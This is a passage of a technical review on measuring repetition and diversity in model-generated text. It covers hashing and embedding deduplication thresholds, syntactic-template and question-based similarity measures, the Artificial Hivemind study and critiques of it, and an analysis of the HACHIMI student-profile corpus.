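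The near-copy also goes undetected because the texts are so short. In a 12-word profile, each word is about 8% of the text. If two 400-word profiles differed only in those same two slots, their cosine similarity would be at least 0.995 and their Jaccard similarity about 0.99, so MinHash would detect the pair and SimHash usually would.

Detection therefore depends on the share of the text that lies in slots. If two texts are equally long and a share f of their n-grams differs, their Jaccard similarity is (1 − f)/(1 + f). A threshold of 0.85 allows f to be at most 8%, and 0.90 allows 5%. Each isolated changed word alters two word 2-grams, so the detector stops reporting a template once about 4% of the words vary at a threshold of 0.85, or 3% at 0.90. A model that fills in a new name, subject, hobby and family detail every few sentences easily exceeds both limits.

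### What looser thresholds cost

The SimHash limit would have to rise to about 12 bits to catch A and B more often than not. The number of false alarms at that limit depends on how similar ordinary pairs are. The table gives the expected number of false alarms among the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs in a million profiles, first if the profiles have no n-grams in common and then if every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Profiles generated from one prompt are closer to the second case, because they share a subject and many stock phrases.

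| Limit | Chance of catching A and B | False alarms at cosine 0 | False alarms at cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.1% | 0.001 | 15,000 |
| 6 bits | 3% | 2 | 4 million |
| 12 bits | 58% | 110,000 | 3.7 billion |

With a limit of 12 bits, the list of suspected copies would be useless without a second check. The search would also be slower. A program has to cut the fingerprint into 13 blocks of about 5 bits to guarantee that at least one block is identical when 12 bits may differ, and a lookup in a million fingerprints then returns about 30,000 candidates instead of 16.

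A looser MinHash threshold can instead flag pairs whose overlap consists of wording the task demands, even when an exact check confirms that the overlap meets the threshold. If the prompt asks for a fixed set of headings and ratings, the texts for two quite different children can easily reach 0.5. Removing those parts before hashing would help. Henzinger makes a similar suggestion for the standard text on web pages.

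Comparing fewer pairs also limits false alarms. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) looks for templated Wikipedia articles in South Slavic languages by first clustering the articles, then using MinHash only within each cluster. A builder could similarly compare only profiles of children with the same grade and achievement level, but this would miss templates that run across groups.

### Checking a random sample of pairs

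Some evaluations estimate duplication from randomly chosen pairs instead of searching the whole collection. Jiang and colleagues applied 64-bit SimHash on character 3-grams to random pairs of their student profiles, and report no near-duplicate pairs in their corpus, compared with 157 in a single-pass comparison set. A result of zero is stronger evidence of low duplication when the sample contains more pairs.

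If a share p of all pairs are near-duplicates, m random pairs contain none with probability (1 − p)^m, the same formula as for missing a rare type of student. This probability falls to 5% when pm is about 3. So if m random pairs contain no near-duplicates, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/m.

For a million sampled pairs, the limit is 3 in a million. Across all 5 × 10¹¹ pairs in the corpus, that is 1.5 million duplicate pairs, enough for one profile to appear more than 1,700 times. If every profile in the corpus had exactly one twin, only one pair in a million would be a duplicate, and a sample of a million pairs would miss all the duplicates 37% of the time.

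Sampling profiles instead of pairs works much better. A builder can pick 1,000 profiles at random and compare each one with the entire corpus. This takes a billion comparisons of 64-bit fingerprints, which an ordinary computer can do easily. If none of the 1,000 has a near-copy, the builder can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of all profiles have one. In the corpus of twins, the builder would find a near-copy with the first profile. Banding or sorted blocks also make a full search practical, so there is little reason to rely on random pairs except to estimate the average distance.

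### Comparing embeddings instead of n-grams

Embedding-based deduplication can connect Lingo and Chhajer's "smart water bottle" with their "intelligent hydration vessel", which no n-gram threshold can do. A program embeds each text, finds the nearest earlier texts by cosine similarity, and drops the new text if one of them is too close.

CuratorKIT offers this alongside exact matching and MinHash. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.92 in their example, though researchers disagree about where to set such thresholds. CuratorKIT saves the embeddings on disk, so it can reject a paraphrase of a profile it accepted in an earlier run. It finds neighbours with FAISS, a library for fast approximate search, or by comparing the new text with every stored one.

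Removing near-copies by comparing embeddings can also remove distinct people. An embedding mainly reflects what a text is about, so two different children with the same interests and difficulties may get very similar vectors. A simulation of a real school would then be missing pupils who ought to be there.

Comparing embeddings also takes more computation and storage than hashing. The embedding model has to process every text. If it produces 1,536 numbers of 4 bytes each for every profile, a million profiles take up about 6 gigabytes, and comparing all pairs exactly takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. A modern graphics processor can do this in minutes, but the work grows with the square of the number of texts. Larger collections therefore need an approximate search, which can miss some neighbours.

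Charikar's random planes work for any vectors, so a builder can also hash the embeddings to save space. Sixty-four bits are too few for this. Two texts with a cosine of 0.92 would differ in about 8 bits and two with a cosine of 0.85 in about 11, both with a standard deviation of about 3, so the two groups would overlap heavily. With 1,024 bits, the averages are 131 and 181 and the standard deviations are 11 and 12, which separates the groups well. Each fingerprint still takes only 128 bytes.

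## Finding shared templates and ideas when the wording differs

Two embeddings can have a high cosine because the texts share a template, an idea or only a subject, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases. To detect a template like the one Omar's profile shares with A, a program has to replace the words with something more general before it compares the texts.

### Repeated sequences of parts of speech

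Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, used software to label each word in a corpus with its part of speech. They counted runs of four to eight labels and treated the 100 most frequent runs of a given length as templates. They then measured the share of texts that contain at least one template and the number of templates per word.

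Replacing each word with its part of speech turns profile A, "Mia is a quiet student who loves art but struggles with maths", into name, verb, article, adjective, noun, pronoun, verb, noun, conjunction, verb, preposition, noun. This sequence contains seven overlapping runs of six labels. Profile B, in which Leo loves music, contains the same seven runs, and so does "Omar is a loud boy who hates chess but excels at physics". Profile C, "Ana is a shy pupil; drawing delights her, algebra does not", contains none of them.

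With runs of five labels, C does share one with A, because "Ana is a shy pupil" has the same labels as "Mia is a quiet student". But D also shares one with A, even though Tom's and Mia's profiles are unrelated. "School and argues with referees" has the same labels as "art but struggles with maths". Short runs like these turn up in any English text, so a match on five labels is weak evidence of a template.

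In one experiment, nine models each wrote short summaries of reviews for about 500 films. On average, 95% of the summaries contained a template of six labels, compared with 46% of summaries by people and 29% of the reviews themselves. For medical evidence reviews, the figures were closer, at 88% for models and 83% for people, because people also write these to a formula. A high rate is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the rate in human texts of the same kind.

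Length matters too, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The human film summaries had 0.040 templates per word. OLMo 7B and GPT-4o had 0.041, so their difference from the human summaries nearly disappears after adjusting for length. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models still had far more, at 0.123 and 0.151. On news, the human texts had 0.013 templates per word and the models' texts had between 0.024 and 0.042.

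The share of texts with a template also stops being informative once almost every text has one. Finke and colleagues found a template in all the TinyStories stories and in 88.9% of their own, more varied collection. The number of templates per token separates the two collections better, at 0.026 for TinyStories and 0.016 for theirs. Even a varied corpus has 100 most frequent runs, so someone checking a persona bank needs a comparison corpus of similar size.

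Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 0.95 hardly changed the template rate for film summaries, which stayed near 97%. About 75% of the templates in OLMo's output were among the 50,000 most common six-label sequences in a sample of its pretraining text, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The model had already learned the templates by the first saved copy, long before post-training, though later training may still affect how often it uses each one.

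### The questions that a passage answers

Part-of-speech runs rarely extend beyond a sentence, so they can miss a plan that two long profiles share. Both profiles might describe temperament first, then a hobby, then a difficulty at school, without sharing any sentence structure. *QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for such plans, based on a linguistic theory that treats a text as a series of answers to unstated questions.

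GPT-4o first divides each text into segments, removes names and other details, and writes one or two general questions that each segment answers. It then looks for the sentences in the other text that answer each question. Let A_q be the set of those sentences for question q. The similarity of segment i in the first text to segment j in the second is the average, over i's questions, of

(number of sentences of A_q that are in j) / (number of sentences in A_q)

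Suppose segment i produces only one question, "What does the child find difficult?" Four sentences of the other profile answer it, and three of them are in the second paragraph, so the segment's similarity to that paragraph is 0.75. If the calculation in the other direction gives 0.5, the final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.6. Two segments count as aligned only if the similarity exceeds a threshold in both directions.

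For the short profiles, the questions might be "What is the child's temperament?", "What does the child enjoy?" and "What does the child find hard?"

| Compared with A | Shared runs of six labels (out of 7) | A's three questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| B: same template, mostly the same words | 7 | 3 |
| Omar: same template, mostly different words | 7 | 1 |
| C: same idea, different template | 0 | 3 |
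| D: unrelated | 0 | 0 |

Omar's result depends on how general the questions are. His profile doesn't mention anything he enjoys or finds hard, but it contains answers to "How does the child feel about a pastime?" and "How does the child do in a school subject?", so with those questions it matches A completely. A match therefore indicates a shared plan, even if the answers are opposites. If the prompt requires every profile to cover the same headings, they will all match by design, and the measure is useful only within each heading.

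To test the method, six linguistics students identified the sentences that answered each question, which produced labels for 3,584 pairs of segments. Agreement with these labels was measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. QUDsim scored 0.38, GPT-4o mini scored 0.36 when simply asked to rate structural similarity, and embeddings scored 0.29. For creative writing, QUDsim led GPT-4o mini by more, 0.32 to 0.24. These scores are low, partly because the task is subjective. The sentences that two annotators chose overlapped by only 45% on average.

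Namuduri and colleagues found that model-written obituaries of different people followed more similar plans than obituaries by New York Times journalists. They also asked models for a story in which the head of NASA explains to an incoming president why the Earth's flatness is a secret, and for a variant in which the Earth is the centre of the solar system. Two of Gemini's stories and one of GPT-4o's went through the same stages, including a briefing, reasons for the deception and fear of social upheaval. A person given the first prompt wrote a recollection instead. The comparison is small, with 90 texts by three models from 2024 and only ten by people, and the human texts were nearly three times as long.

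### Stock openings and closings

Openings and closings are easier to check. A builder can replace every name with a blank and count how many profiles share the same first few words. A and B then both begin "[name] is a quiet student who", while C and Omar's profile match that opening only in their parts of speech. Doing the same at the end of each profile finds stock closing sentences.

Each model tends to reuse its own opening templates. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models by measuring how much the opening templates of answers to the same prompt differed. The average distance was 0.07 between two answers from the same model and 0.32 between answers from different models, close to the 0.36 for random pairs.

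### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of shared ideas, covering both repetition within one model and similarity between models. Its research group is different from the one behind the million student profiles. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the Allen School (2026), the computer science school of several of its authors.

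The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 of them as a test set. One was for a metaphor involving time, and another was for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. The researchers tested more than 70 models and included 25 of them in the main results. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

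One study measured repetition by embedding answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers that one model gave to the same request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Min-p sampling at a temperature of 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% had one above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two models gave the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though both are Qwen models and may share much of their training. For each request, the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250 came from about eight models on average.

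The paper reduces the embeddings of the time metaphors to two dimensions and plots them. It describes two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How similar are answers with different ideas?

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang, Chai and colleagues used random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request would beat this baseline, because they share a subject, vocabulary and format.

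Their alternative baseline consists of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. They used the original study's data, with answers from 43 models to 50 of the requests, and separated the ideas in two ways. First, they clustered the embeddings. Second, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and label each answer's main idea, without using embeddings.

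| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, original study with min-p | not reported | 81% | 61% |

How to interpret an average cosine depends on the baseline, which is the cosine between answers with different ideas. Suppose answers with the same idea have a cosine of 0.9. If the baseline is 0.11, an average of 0.8 implies that 87% of pairs share an idea. If the baseline is 0.7, the same average implies only 50%. A and D could likewise have a cosine near 0.7 just because both are one-sentence descriptions of a child.

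Some of the effect remains, since the original pairs exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. This ratio is approximate because the 61% comes from min-p sampling and may not be a share of individual pairs. The original text describes it as one, but the accompanying chart seems to show averages for each request, as the chart for ordinary sampling does, and averages vary less than single pairs.

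The new baseline could be too high because all its answers come from models. If models share a way of writing about a given subject, that style raises the similarity even between different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for a general style by comparing answers to different requests. The median similarity was 0.111 within one model and 0.109 between models, so style adds almost nothing when the subjects differ. They could not rule out an effect when the subject is the same, because that would require answers from people.

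They make a similar objection to the count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 answers could come from one model. If the models were indistinguishable, about 22 of the 25 would appear on average. Eight is between these, and nobody has worked out how many of 25 writers would appear if they differed as much as people do.

### One dominant image and a long tail

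Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the claim about two clusters. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and did the same for 11 other topics, including love, travel and the internet. Two-dimensional plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, and capturing 90% took at least 60 dimensions. Three clustering methods all found more than two clusters for every topic, although the number varied widely between methods.

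Clusters of embeddings don't always correspond to ideas, so Claude Fable 5 also labelled what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (The total exceeds 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 answers from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Both sets had one dominant image and many rare ones.

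Even with this correction, the answers are not varied. Across all the comparisons in the 750 answers, the effective number of images was 6.2, but much of that variety came from 132 answers that listed several options. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. A persona bank with one kind of child in 85% of its profiles would have a serious problem, however many other kinds appeared in the rest.

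The tail does matter for the remedy, because if the models sometimes produce other images when the prompt doesn't request them, a better prompt might draw out more. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the original study had no basis for looking to training for the solution. They cite the tail and a test in which rewording the prompt raised measured diversity. The study's evidence was the failure of min-p sampling, which may not increase diversity anyway.

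The topic of time was also a favourable example for the original claim. Of the 12 topics, it had the least varied answers within each model and the third least varied when the researchers pooled all the models. But the general finding of repetition also applied to the newer models, whose answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.805 across the 12 topics.

The original authors do not seem to have published a separate reply, but a revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious on each point. It describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" instead of two clusters. It calls the random pairs a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline", and presents training as one part of a broader solution. It does not explain the changes.

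### What people's answers add

Neither study compares the models with people. A river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so most people in a group might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received from online workers.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and, as a baseline, 102 people. The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork. Forward Flow gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. The main comparison uses seven models from different developers. The table gives the average embedding distance between the answers of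 two models and between the answers of two people.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models and the people responded to the same prompts, so the shared subject cannot explain the difference. The form of the answers explains part of it. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word answers to the Alternative Uses Task, the models' average rose to 0.708 and the people's to 0.850, which halved the gap. They had also removed 12 of the original 114 participants as suspected bots, and found roughly similar human variety in older data from before chatbots were common.

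This is better evidence of shared ideas than a cosine threshold, but it concerns short lists of words. It also compares one model with another, so it can't show how much a thousand answers from a single model would differ from a thousand people's answers.

### Separating content from form

A single similarity score also doesn't show which features the answers share. Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures that cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. To find out which ones matter to readers, they had eight people rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, 90 pairs of answers to the same requests, with three ratings per pair. The raters first judged overall similarity, then meaning and form separately.

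Overall similarity depended mostly on meaning (rank correlation of 0.71 after adjusting for form) and less on form (0.33 after adjusting for meaning). In one example, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave them only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity because the answers differed in both content and layout.

Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.54 for BLEU, which only counts shared n-grams, and 0.61 for a measure that uses the same embedding model to match the two answers sentence by sentence. The ranking is uncertain because, with 90 pairs, the true value behind a correlation of 0.42 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The small study by Jain and colleagues found that embeddings did better than word-based scores, but its annotators judged a different question, whether answers differed meaningfully.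 Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with the ratings of form, which were best predicted by the use of lists.

The researchers then compared 18 models on 279 requests, after removing any instructions about style from the prompts. Each model gave at least 30 usable answers per request. For each measure they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model (D_intra), from different models (D_inter), and in random pairs drawn from all requests and models (D_random). They combined these into a normalised similarity:

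N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

| Measure | D_intra | D_inter | D_random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
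| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Closing template | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The contrast between the measures is informative, but the high value for embeddings depends on using as a reference the random pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. If the reference were instead answers to the same request that express different ideas, about 0.3 apart, N would fall from 0.905 to 0.62. The 0.3 comes from another embedding model, so this is only an illustration. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a ranking and report the raw distances alongside it.

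### Are models becoming more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each of the 100 requests from the Hivemind study once and did the Alternative Uses Task once for each of ten objects. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and measured the embedding distance between models from different developers within each group.

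For the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the 100 requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep developers with many models from dominating the results, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per developer in each group. The trend was downward in every repetition for both sets of prompts.

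Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. On most of the measures that changed significantly, answers from the same model became more similar over time, while answers from different models became less similar. The distance between answers within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 and rose on 14.

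| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | +3.2% |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | +78.0% |
| Opening template | +85.1% |
| Closing template | +169.0% |

Embedding distance between models, the measure the two studies share, fell in both. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that models are converging in what they create. Qiu and colleagues infer less from it because the sentence-level measure moved the other way.

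Embedding distance between models can also fall without the models moving closer together. If every embedding has length 1, the average distance between the answers of two models is

D_inter = ½(D₁ + D₂) + ½|m₁ − m₂|²

where D₁ and D₂ are the average distances within each model, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of their embeddings. In the comparison of 18 models, the 0.176 between models consists of 0.101 from variation within models and 0.075 from the separation of their averages. If every model became half as varied and the separation stayed the same, the distance would fall to about 0.126, or by 29%. With one answer per model and prompt, Patel and colleagues can't tell this apart from real convergence.

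Changes in answer length could also contribute. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, and they name response length as something still to check. Wenger and Kenett found that a prompt that drew longer answers to this task made the models look slightly more alike.

The evidence for divergence has its own weaknesses. Qiu and colleagues calculated statistical significance by resampling the prompts but not the models, so a change of style at one or two of the five developers could produce a significant trend. The sizes and architectures of the models also changed from year to year. A count such as 14 out of 21 gives closing phrases the same weight as content. For someone who wants varied personas, the 9.6% rise in sentence-level distance is more relevant than the 169% rise for closing phrases. The evidence for increased repetition within each model is stronger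 than the evidence for divergence, and this repetition matters more to anyone who builds a population with a single model.

### What a fair comparison needs

A claim that answers are too similar needs a reference set to compare them with. The disputes above suggest that the first requirement for this set is answers to the same request, in the same format and at similar length. Otherwise the measure picks up the subject and layout, or the conventions of a genre, as with the medical reviews.

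Interpreting a similarity score such as 0.8 also requires pairs known to express the same idea and pairs known to express different ones. People should judge the pairs, or at least the judgments should come from a method independent of the measure being tested. Schaeffer and colleagues supplied the pairs with different ideas, but they used a language model or the embeddings themselves to sort them. They found that cosine similarity was only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea.

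The reference should include many human answers to each request, with safeguards against answers written by a chatbot. The comparison has to include the share of answers that use each idea, because one dominant idea plus many rare ones can have the same average distance between answers as a set of mild variations on a theme. For claims about several models, each model must also answer each request many times, to separate variation within models from differences between them.

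Base models are easier to obtain as a reference than comparable human texts, because they can answer exactly the same prompts as their post-trained versions. Peter and colleagues used them to study answers about climate solutions, which they sorted into 48 topics. They consider this reference conservative, because a base model has already lost some of the variety in human writing. To keep irrelevant text from counting as variety, they compared only keywords about climate solutions. This comparison can't show whether each topic appears in the right proportion.

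For a simulated school, the best reference would be teachers' descriptions of real pupils, written with the same headings and length as the generated profiles. If the teachers and the model both described 40% of the pupils as quiet and artistic, many pairs of generated profiles could have a cosine similarity above 0.8 without the simulated pupils being too alike.

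## Quota scheduling and duplicate removal in a corpus of one million student profiles

Developers of a simulated school can try to prevent repetition without changing the model. Quota scheduling sets in advance how many profiles each combination of attributes must have, and duplicate removal rejects any profile that a detector flags as too similar to another. Jiang and colleagues used both to build HACHIMI, a corpus of one million profiles of students in Grades 1 to 12, and compared some of the results with single-pass profiles from the same model.

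### From a slot to a finished profile

A scheduler first creates slots that each fix a student's grade, gender, achievement level and preferred group of subjects. The groups are sciences, humanities, arts and sport, and languages with biology. One of the paper's example slots also specifies high psychological risk, but the list of constraints the model receives does not include risk.

Five agents, each a separate prompt to Qwen2.5-72B, then fill in the profile. The first writes the name, age and stage of development, the second the strong and weak subjects, the third personality and values, the fourth social relations and creativity, and the fifth mental health. They share a draft, so the mental health agent has access to details such as whether the student is failing physics.

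A validator checks the draft against 15 rules. Some are formal, such as the rules that the age must fit the grade to within a year and that no subject may be both strong and weak. Others need judgment, such as the rule that values, social life, schoolwork and mental health must not contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues call the validator rule-based, but they print a prompt that asks a language model to list violations of all 15 rules, so a model evidently does some of the checking. The agent responsible for a faulty part rewrites it, for at most three rounds. In the published algorithm, a profile that still fails doesn't enter the corpus.

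Finally, the system computes a SimHash fingerprint for each profile, discards any profile within 3 bits of another, and generates a replacement. Without replacements, the most repetitive cells would end up with too few profiles. *PersonaFactory* describes a cruder system that caps the number of profiles in each cell but does not add profiles to cells that have too few.

The pipeline produced about 10,000 profiles an hour on 32 H100 graphics processors, so the whole corpus took about 100 hours.

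### The comparison with single-pass profiles

For the baseline, the same model wrote each profile in one call, with no scheduler, separate agents, validator or duplicate removal. Jiang and colleagues ran the same evaluation program on 10,000 profiles from each method. The last row of the table is the mean Hamming distance d converted to a cosine, cos(πd/64).

| Measure | Single-pass | HACHIMI |
|---|---|---|
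| Profiles with a hard error | 12.03% | 0% |
| Profiles with a warning | 25.33% | 0.82% |
| Distinct-1 | 0.233 | 0.329 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.459 | 0.789 |
| Near-duplicate pairs | 157 | 0 |
| Mean Hamming distance (of 64 bits) | 21.64 | 29.86 |
| Implied cosine | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Hard errors range from serious ones, such as a teenager at a toddler's stage of development, to trivial ones, such as an identifier that departs from the pattern "li3_gan4". The paper doesn't divide the 12% by type or print the baseline's prompt, which may have omitted some of the requirements the single-pass model failed. HACHIMI's validator enforces nearly the same requirements during generation, so a rate of zero mainly confirms that the validator works. This is useful to anyone who needs well-formed records, but it doesn't show whether the profiles are varied.

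The researchers also evaluated 151,426 profiles from the corpus and found no hard errors, no near-duplicates, and warnings on 0.06%. Distinct-1 was 0.404 and distinct-2 was 0.830. The mean distance was 27.48 bits, which implies a cosine of 0.22.

These figures don't fit those for the 10,000 HACHIMI profiles in the table. At a rate of 0.06%, a random 10,000 would include about 6 profiles with warnings, but the matched set had 82. The gap in distinct-1 is also far too large to be due to chance. Perhaps the matched set came from a different run, though the paper doesn't say so. The estimated similarity between two HACHIMI profiles depends heavily on the sample, since the implied cosine is 0.10 in one and 0.22 in the other.

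### Scores that barely register a template

The paper presents distinct-n as a corpus-level score, but its appendix defines it as a character-level score calculated for each profile and then averaged. The reported values confirm the appendix's definition because they are too high for a score pooled across profiles. If each profile had 900 characters, 10,000 profiles would contain 9 million characters. Chinese writing uses only a few thousand different characters, so pooled distinct-1 would be below 0.001.

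Such an average cannot measure reuse between profiles, so the rise in distinct-2 means only that single-pass profiles repeat more of their own wording or are longer, since length also lowers the score. The paper gives no lengths for the baseline. The two HACHIMI samples also show that the score has little to do with similarity between profiles, because the larger sample has the higher distinct-n even though its profiles are more similar to each other.

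Two other checks for templates also cover only one profile at a time. The evaluator labels a profile "template-like" if its paragraphs on values, creativity and mental health overlap too much with each other. Under rule 13, the validator must reject mechanical repetition, but it receives only the current draft.

The prompts require every profile to follow the same outline. The paragraph on values must cover seven dimensions, from moral character to family, and give each a level such as "high" or "relatively low" with a brief reason. The paragraph on creativity must do the same for eight dimensions and end with a summary. The section on social relations must describe the background, a key event and the impact, in that order. Every agent also receives an example of acceptable output, and the first agent's prompt includes the instruction to "strictly mimic structure, only change content".

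The only complete profile in the paper follows this plan. Shihan Wang is a reserved 13-year-old who loves art and struggles with mathematics, English and physics. The description covers the dimensions of her values and creativity in the same order as the prompts and gives a level for each.

Reports can reasonably share a plan, since a school might well want the same headings for every child. But the scores can't show whether the reports are varied or are one report with the levels changed. Six level words across 15 dimensions allow 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, patterns, so a million profiles could each have a different pattern while their sentences and stories hardly varied.

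SimHash on character 3-grams barely detects that two profiles share a plan. Suppose a profile has 900 characters and must name 19 things: the 15 dimensions, overall mental state, happiness, and the risks of depression and anxiety. If each name is four characters long, it contributes two 3-grams, so the names account for 38 of the profile's roughly 900 3-grams. Two profiles that shared the whole plan but no other wording would have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. The order of the dimensions has almost no effect, because SimHash adds up the n-grams wherever they occur.

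The same thing happens in other generated biographies. *Synonymix* (2026) describes life stories whose facts differed but whose structure and style were remarkably similar. Several mentioned a fluorescent lamp and the kitchen floor. Sharing a phrase or two like these would not bring two long texts near a 3-bit limit.

### One detector as both filter and score

The pipeline uses SimHash to remove near-copies, and the evaluator uses it again to count any that remain. If both apply the same features and the same limit to the same pairs, the count must be zero, however repetitive the profiles are by other measures. The paper calls the evaluator's limit T but doesn't give its value. The zero count would be more informative if T were 10 bits than if it were 3.

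According to one of the paper's descriptions, the filter checks for near-copies only within the same stratum, whereas the evaluator draws pairs from the whole set. With 96 strata of equal size, only about one random pair in 96 comes from a single stratum. Most of the evaluator's pairs would then be pairs the filter had never compared, which counts in the pipeline's favour. But they would also differ in grade, gender or achievement level, and the prompts already push such profiles apart, so this would be an easy test to pass.

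The paper doesn't give the number of pairs the evaluator samples, so the zero result doesn't put a definite limit on how many near-copies remain. But if the evaluator drew the same number of pairs from each set, the difference between 157 and zero is far too large to be chance, and single-pass generation does produce more near-copies.

Filter-and-resample works well against copies but poorly against templates. A 900-character profile that differs from an existing one in five scattered characters has about an even chance of passing a 3-bit limit on character 3-grams. The replacement for a rejected profile comes from the same prompt, so the model is likely to describe the same typical child in slightly different words, and the filter will accept the result.

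A stricter filter has the opposite problem. Suppose an invented model describes one quiet, artistic child in 80% of its profiles and each of twenty others in 1%. If a filter could recognise these types and allowed each only once, the model would need about 360 attempts on average to produce all 21. It could never produce a twenty-second, because a filter can only select from what the model writes. The filter would also reduce the quiet child's share from 80% to about 5%, which is accurate only if about 5% of real students are like that child.

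### Four changes at once

HACHIMI differs from the baseline in its quotas, its separate agents, its validator and its duplicate removal. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to the framework as a whole. They report no ablation experiment, which would remove one component at a time, so it is unclear which of the four made the profiles more varied.

Duplicate removal can account for the missing near-copies but for very little of the greater average distance. Near-copies within 3 bits can make up at most about 4% of the sampled single-pass pairs, because a larger share would have pushed the standard deviation above the reported 3.65 bits. Removing all of these pairs would raise the mean distance by less than 1 bit, and the gap between the methods is 8.2 bits.

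That greater distance is the paper's best evidence that HACHIMI profiles differ more from each other, because it is the only score that compares typical pairs. Several mechanisms could produce it. Quotas spread the profiles evenly over grades and levels, whereas an unguided model might write about the same age group repeatedly. Separate prompts draw out more detail on each topic, and each prompt contains a "diversity seed" that changes with each call. The validator seems the least likely cause because it checks profiles one by one, though its revisions might remove some stock phrases.

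A full ablation of the four components would have taken about 16 hours on the same machines, roughly a sixth of the time the corpus took. Turning each component on or off gives 16 versions, and the machines could generate 10,000 profiles for each version in an hour. The most useful single addition would be a one-call prompt that includes the slot's grade, gender, level and subjects. If its profiles were also about 30 bits apart, the quotas would explain that distance, and the five agents would matter mainly for consistency.

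Comparing profiles within a cell would also help. Two profiles of Grade 8 girls with low achievement are a much harder test of variety than profiles of a first-grader and a school leaver. A measure that the filter doesn't use, such as shared sequences of parts of speech, would avoid the circularity.

### What quotas correct, and how far they go

Models produce skewed populations when the demographics are left unspecified. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models invented people from answers to a personality test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced too many women, two Llama models produced too many men, and 29% of GPT-4o's people were non-binary. None of the models produced any Muslims or Jews in the basic version of the test.

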